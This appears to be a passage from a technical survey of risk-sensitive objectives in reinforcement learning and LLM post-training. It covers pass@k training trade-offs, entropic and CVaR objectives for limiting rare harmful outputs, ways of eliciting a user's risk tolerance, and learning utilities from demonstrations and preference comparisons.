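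Training a language model for pass@k can harm its pass@1, even though the gradients of the two objectives point in the same direction for any single problem. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to all problems sharing the same model parameters. An update that helps with a hard problem can make the model worse at easy ones, and pass@k training puts most of the weight on hard problems.

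Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five independent runs raised pass@8 from 83.8% to 85.5% but lowered pass@1 from 70.1% to 67.7%. The average gradients for the two scores were almost at right angles at first and pointed in increasingly opposed directions as training continued. RS-GRPO also favours hard problems, so it could cause the same interference, though its weights are much less extreme.

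Under some pass@k methods, the model also stops learning from problems it usually solves. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the formula for Chen and colleagues' advantages. With k = 4 and 16 answers sampled per problem, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, while a lone wrong answer gets 0 because any group of four answers includes a correct one.

The estimator in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* has a different weakness. It scores an answer by how much it raises the best reward in a group. This score can never be negative, so wrong answers get a weight of 0 instead of a penalty. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a baseline that makes the advantages average to zero in every batch. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this cut the variance of the gradient by 77.4% and raised pass@256 by 2.4%. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B,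 it raised pass@256 by 5.2%. The low scores of *Pass@K Policy Optimization* in the table are therefore weak evidence against pass@k as an objective.

### Changing β during training

Jiang and colleagues tried lowering β over time and giving harder problems a higher β, but neither gave a better pass@1 than a fixed β of 2. Later researchers had more success in other settings.

Yu and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which start with masked text and reveal several words or word fragments at a time. Their method lowers β as the model reveals each block of text, for example from 1.5 to 0.75. On SDAR-4B, its pass@64 was higher than GRPO's by 8.9 points on the AIME 2024 competition problems and 10.0 points on the 2025 set. A constant β of 1.5 accounted for nearly 8 points of each gain, so the experiment is also a useful independent test of the original method. The gains remained when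 Yu and colleagues rescaled the advantages to GRPO's overall size, so larger updates alone do not explain them. However, they chose their settings and checkpoints using the same tests they report, and they did not repeat the training runs.

An adjustable β seems more useful when rewards are continuous and the goal is one excellent solution. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) continue training a model on the problem they want to solve. As solutions improve, the differences between them shrink. At β = 2, rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 give weights exp(βr) that differ by only 2%, so the model learns little from the better one.

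Their method therefore chooses β separately for each group of answers. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), it gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(βr) and sets β so that the KL divergence from equal probabilities is ln 2. The probabilities are then as concentrated as if they were divided equally among half of the answers.

In one test, the model wrote code for a graphics processor. All four versions in the table reused earlier solutions in the same way. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

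| Training objective | Fastest program (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | 1,203 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | 1,484 |
| Average reward | 1,986 |
| No training | 2,061 |

The comparison covers one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a β schedule tuned to the task might narrow the gap. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a larger β can also reduce exploration, because it favours answers that already score well over approaches that score poorly now but might lead to better answers. *CURIO* therefore adds a separate curiosity bonus.

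### Caution across problems

In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a risk-averse objective for the same purpose. They group problems into bundles, add up the scores in each, and give extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles. They report higher pass@1 and pass@k than with GRPO in mathematics, programming and tasks that include images.

It may seem contradictory that risk-seeking and risk-averse objectives both help. But with rewards of 0 and 1, the entropic objective for one problem is

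(1/β) log( 1 + p(e^β − 1) )

For positive β, this is a concave function of p. The objective is therefore risk-seeking about individual answers but favours success spread across problems, so it also gives extra weight to the problems the model solves least often. Applying a negative β to each answer would instead concentrate training on problems the model already solves.

*RiskPO* may also work partly because its formula never gives a bundle a positive weight. Training therefore pushes the model away from the answers in poor bundles without reinforcing those in good ones, which could preserve variety by itself.

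### Rare harmful outputs

Developers also use risk measures to prevent harmful outputs, because the worst answers matter more than the best in this setting. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on scores that predict human preferences. Safety versions often limit the average harm, but a low average can still include rare, severe harm. If one answer in 1,000 has a harm score of 100 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1, the same as if every answer scored 0.1. The worst 1% of answers average 10 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

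In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) replaced the average with CVaR. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-J to continue film reviews positively and other texts without toxic language. As in CeSoR, training gradually moved from all the samples to only the worst ones. These models did better than ones trained with ordinary RLHF, especially on the most negative or toxic prompts.

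A continuation can score higher even when it fits the rest of the review badly. In one example, the review called a film awful and its plot stupid, and the cautious model continued that the acting "was fantastic". This scored 0.69, compared with −1.50 for ordinary RLHF.

A fixed α may be too cautious for creative writing and too lax for medical advice. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains one model over a range of α values and lets the user choose α afterwards. It uses the optimized certainty equivalent form of CVaR, with a small network that predicts the best b for each prompt and α. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed about as well as models trained separately for each α. Feeding α into the model's parameters controlled its behaviour more reliably than stating α in the prompt.

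*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires that, for every level of harm, the trained model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed it. The resulting models were more robust to safety violations than models trained with a limit on average harm, and about as helpful. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) instead applies a nested risk measure at each token, the word or word fragment a model writes in one step.

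Like other cautious agents, cautious language models can learn from rare failures only if their samples include some. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) presents a method that learns to sample low-reward answers more often.

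## Where the utility function comes from

Designers usually choose β or α, though Liu and colleagues let the user of their language model choose α after training. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses who should set the risk attitude of an AI agent that acts on a person's behalf. People's attitudes to risk vary widely, and users are unlikely to approve of an agent that takes risks they would refuse. Developers also have a stake, because a reckless agent can expose them to legal, reputational and moral liability. As a compromise, the developer could set a permitted range and let the user choose within it. With exponential utility, whoever chooses the number can easily misread it.

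### The units of β

The exponent in exp(βR) must be a pure number, so β has units of one over reward, or 1/euro if rewards are in euros. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore moves the β at which the choice switches between road and bridge from −0.081 to −0.0081.

A longer horizon can have the same effect. Suppose the agent must commit to one route for ten trips. The unknown bridge then returns a total of 100 in environment A and 0 in B, while the road returns 50, so the switching point is again −0.0081 even though no reward has changed. For ten crossings of the random bridge, the switching point stays at −0.081, because entropic values add when gambles are independent.

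The product of |β| and the largest possible return is more informative than β alone. At β = −0.01, an agent is almost risk-neutral if its return can't exceed 10, but strongly risk-averse if its return can reach 1,000. In the second case, it may need about 220 times as many episodes as a risk-neutral agent, according to Essakine and Vernade's formula. In discounted problems with rewards between 0 and 1, the corresponding number is |β|/(1 − γ). *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a sample size that guarantees a good policy, and that size grows exponentially with |β|/(1 − γ).

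Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that researchers typically normalise rewards, which makes values of β easier to compare. The designer still has to convert β back to the original reward units to interpret it. For example, the paper's inventory problem divides a shop's profit by 40, so a β of −1 corresponds to −0.025 per unit of profit.

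### Asking one question

A single stated indifference is enough to find β. Suppose a user values a sure return c as much as one crossing of the bridge. Then

e^(βc) = 0.6e^(10β) + 0.4

The entropic value of the bridge rises steadily with β, so each answer between 0 and 10 corresponds to exactly one β.

| Sure return that the user values as much as the bridge | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
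| β | −0.275 | −0.167 | −0.081 | 0 | 0.091 |

Small differences in the answer matter. A user who says 4 instead of 5 doubles the agent's risk aversion.

Decision Science News' *Risk tolerance* describes a question from Bob Clemen, who wrote a textbook on decision analysis. The user imagines an even chance of winning x or losing x/2, and names the largest x at which they would still accept. At that point,

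0.5e^(βx) + 0.5e^(−βx/2) = 1

Substituting z = e^(−βx/2) turns this into (z − 1)(z² − z − 1) = 0. The useful root is the golden ratio, 1.618, which gives β = −0.96/x. The answer x is therefore almost equal to 1/|β|, which decision analysts call the risk tolerance. Someone who stops at x = 12 has a β of about −0.08, close to the value at which the agent switches between road and bridge.

It's also possible to ask only about losses, because with a negative β a large enough loss can rule out a gamble however much the agent might win. If the loss L has probability p, this happens when p × exp(|β|L) reaches 1, or

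|β| = ln(1/p)/L

*Interpretation of the Risk Tolerance Coefficient in Terms of Maximum Acceptable Loss* uses this relationship to explain risk tolerance to decision makers. If L is the most someone would expose to a 1-in-20 chance of total loss, their risk tolerance is about L/3, because ln 20 is very close to 3. The same formula gives the −0.183 at which an agent would not try the unknown bridge, no matter how many future trips it had.

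The question should involve stakes like those the agent will face. In *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet*, Collins discusses a paradox named after the economist Matthew Rabin. Many people would turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. With exponential utility, someone who is just indifferent to that bet has a β of about −0.00091 per dollar. The loss formula implies that they would refuse any coin toss that might cost them more than about $763, even if they could win a billion. Hardly anyone would behave that way, so a β from small bets can make an agent far too cautious about large ones.

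A user's choice between two gambles is less informative about β than a choice between a gamble and a sure return. *Sensitivity Analysis of Risk Tolerance* shows that the preferred gamble can change more than once as risk tolerance rises, so the user's choice may be consistent with several separate ranges of β.

### Keeping rewards and utility apart

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that designers specify the rewards, which describe what happens in the environment, separately from the utility function, which describes how much the user values the result. They borrow the idea from multi-objective problems, where researchers already use utility functions to combine the objectives.

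Their main example is a mining company that has promised to deliver a certain amount of ore. It can carry on as usual or try a riskier excavation that might yield far more. The reward is the amount mined. The utility is

value of the ore − (penalty + h), if the company breaks the contract

and just the value of the ore otherwise, where h is the cost of a damaged reputation. Nobody knows h. Suppose normal operations yield ore worth 100, the excavation yields 200 or 50 with equal probability, and the company has to deliver 80 or pay a penalty of 10. The excavation's expected utility is 125 − 0.5(10 + h), so it is the better choice if h is below 40. The agent can learn both policies, and the managers only have to decide whether the damage would cost more or less than 40.

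The same approach works for risk. The agent learns policies for many values of α, and the user picks one after training. If the user's preferences change, the agent can switch policies without retraining. A single network can learn all the policies by taking the utility's parameters as an extra input, and experience gathered under one setting also helps to train the others. Vamplew and colleagues therefore expect the overhead to be fairly small, but their paper is a proposal without experiments.

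The extra computation comes mainly from curved utility functions. With these, as with CVaR, the agent may need to track past rewards. Reward shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards along the way to speed up learning, can also change which policy is best, so the agent may have to track those extra rewards as a separate objective.

*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that, in problems with several objectives, a set containing the best policy for every increasing utility function can become too large to learn. Using a single adjustable network can also fail. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that behave much the same whatever preference they are given, which happens after training relabels past episodes with the preferences they happened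 to satisfy. Designers of an adjustable risk setting should therefore check that changing the setting changes what the agent does.

### Learning the utility from behaviour

An agent can learn about people's attitude to risk by watching what they do instead of asking them. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) assume that the demonstrator (the person being observed) knows the environment and maximises E[U(R)]. The learner knows the rewards and has to find U.

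In this model, people's choices can depend on what they have already earned. For example, someone with €1,000 may gamble on getting €150 or nothing, while someone with no money takes a sure €50. An agent with exponential utility and no discounting would make the same choice in both cases.

Many utility functions usually fit a person's behavior in a single environment. With U(0) = 0 and U(10) = 1, a person's choice of the road over the bridge shows only that U(5) is at least 0.6. Even if the utility is assumed to be exponential, β could be anything below −0.081. Lazzati and Metelli proved that two utility functions can fit the same demonstrations perfectly and still have no optimal policy in common once the transitions or the rewards change. A policy that is almost optimal under one function can also be much worse under the other.

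Observing the same person in more environments narrows the range. If they also cross when the bridge's chance of success is 0.7, then U(5) is between 0.6 and 0.7, and the β of an exponential utility is between −0.169 and −0.081. Lazzati and Metelli proved that the optimal policies for every possible set of transitions and rewards would determine U completely. No learner could collect that much data, but the result shows that the ambiguity comes from observing too few environments.

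They provide two algorithms. CATY-UL checks a proposed utility function by computing how much expected utility the demonstrator's policy loses compared with the best policy under that function. TRACTOR-UL searches for a function that fits:

1. It finds the best policy for its current guess at U.
2. It compares that policy's returns with the demonstrator's.
3. It raises U at returns that the demonstrator gets more often and lowers U at returns that the demonstrator gets less often.
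4. It adjusts the result so that U still increases with the return, then repeats.

Both algorithms round the rewards to limit the number of possible returns. With four states, three actions and five steps, there could be almost 250,000 different returns, but rounding each reward to a multiple of 0.01 leaves about 500. With enough data, both algorithms are guaranteed to be approximately correct.

To test the model, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members how they would play a game with four levels and five decisions. Players could collect a payment, give it up for a one-in-three chance of moving up a level, or collect double at a one-in-five risk of dropping down. Ten participants changed their decisions depending on how much they had already earned. This is evidence against exponential utility as a description of people, although the sample was small and participants only described what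 they would do.

The researchers also measured how well several utility functions fitted the answers. The table shows how much expected utility the participants' policies would lose if each function were correct.

| Utility function | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Square root | 13% |
| Participant's own, from eight questions about gambles | 22% |
| Linear | 28% |
| Square | 45% |

The measure favours concave functions, which weakens the apparent findings that most participants were cautious and that asking them directly predicted their behaviour poorly. If a policy returns 100 when 400 was possible, the loss is 75% under a linear function, 50% under the square root and 94% under the square, whatever the person's real attitude. The paper's claim that the square root did better than each participant's own function also has two exceptions in the results. In one, the loss was 2% under the participant's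 own function and 25% under the square root.

### Learning from comparisons

Many systems learn their rewards from people's comparisons of two examples of behaviour. If the learner ignores attitudes to risk, it can misrepresent caution as a difference in reward. Suppose a person prefers the road to the bridge. A learner that models people as risk-neutral can fit this choice only by giving a failed crossing a reward below −2.5 instead of its true reward of 0. It would then choose a certain reward of −2 over a certain failed crossing, a choice the person would never make.

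Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, studied this problem with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. The users were also simulated, and followed prospect theory, a model in which people exaggerate small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. A learner that estimated these tendencies along with the rewards chose better actions than one that assumed people judge options by their average outcome. When the users did judge options that way, the simpler learner did better.

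*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting where a person compares two completed episodes, and the person's choice is more predictable when the difference in reward is large. Because the outcomes of both episodes are already known, the comparisons show what the person values but not how they feel about risk. The designer therefore has to supply the risk measure, such as CVaR with a chosen α.

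The algorithm keeps a set of plausible transition probabilities and a set of plausible reward functions, and discards policies that would not be best under any combination of the two. In each episode, it picks the two remaining policies whose values could differ most, runs both and asks a person which result they prefer. Policies have to depend on the whole history because the person judges complete episodes instead of single steps.

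For static risk, Zhao and colleagues proved that regret after K episodes grows at most in proportion to √K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so average regret per episode goes to zero. For CVaR, the bound is also proportional to 1/α. The bound for nested risk has an additional factor that grows as the rarest reachable state becomes harder to reach. If some policy reaches a state only once in 10,000 episodes, this factor is 100. In a small test with four states and six steps, the algorithm had lower regret than a risk-neutral method and an earlier risk-averse one. The proofs assume that rewards are a linear function of known features of the episode.

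### When β changes

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis suggested that an agent might change β over time in problems where uncertainty resolves later. An agent could do this for two very different reasons.

A designer might change β only to help the agent learn. K-learning raises β as data arrive, and CeSoR gradually lowers its risk level, but the designer's goal stays the same in both. A bad schedule makes the agent learn more slowly or end up with a worse policy, and the designer can choose another.

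If the designer's real preference changes, the agent may abandon its own plan. Suppose the agent starts with β = −0.05 and must buy a pass for 0.2 to use the random bridge. Buying the pass and crossing is worth 5.39 − 0.2 = 5.19, so it prefers this plan to the road, which is worth 5. By the time it reaches the river, its β has become −0.1. The bridge is now worth 4.77, so it takes the road and ends up with 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. Taking the road without buying the pass would have given it a sure 5, which is better than a sure 4.8 at any β.

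*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) calls behaviour time-consistent when an agent later makes the choices it expected to make. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) traces the two standard ways to deal with inconsistency to the economist Robert Strotz. A "pre-committer" makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, so it would buy the pass and cross. A "sophisticated" agent predicts its future choices and plans around them, so it would not buy the pass.

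De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty*, take the second approach with an investor whose risk aversion changes randomly. Utilities for different levels of risk aversion have no common scale, so they convert each to a certainty equivalent before combining them. The investor chooses a strategy that is the best response to its own later choices. Unlike an ordinary investor, it adjusts its share of risky assets to prepare for changes in its risk aversion.

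### Preference or tuning parameter

Some researchers treat the utility function as a preference that the designer should settle before training, while others adjust its parameter β until the agent behaves well.

The best argument for tuning is that people find it easier to judge results than to state a β. De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues say the choice of utility function is often the most contentious part of a model. Marthe and colleagues avoid the choice by computing the best policy for every β in a range. This produces only finitely many policies, because each one stays optimal over one or more intervals of β. The road and bridge example has two, and their inventory problem had 20. The shopkeeper can then look at the distribution of profits under each policy and pick one.

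In that problem, the risk-neutral policy had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of earning less than a quarter of the highest possible average profit. The best of the 20 policies reduced this to about 1 in 79,000. A policy that also tracked past profits could have reduced it to 1 in 1.6 million, so choosing among values of β was less safe but simpler to compute.

But tuning β still requires a preference. A shopkeeper who picks the policy with the lowest chance of a bad year has already decided what matters, and uses β only to achieve it. The shopkeeper also knew the environment, so the computed distributions included even very rare failures. A designer who tunes β on observed episodes may see no such failures, and would then conclude that caution only costs money.

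This problem is worse for epistemic risk. A designer who tests agents on the unknown bridge finds that crossing it always succeeds in environment A and always fails in B. Tests in A therefore favour any β above −0.081, and tests in B favour any β below it. The designer can't tell from either result how cautious the agent should have been before anyone knew which environment it was in. To tune β for that situation, the designer would have to simulate many environments drawn from the belief and decide which spread of results is acceptable.
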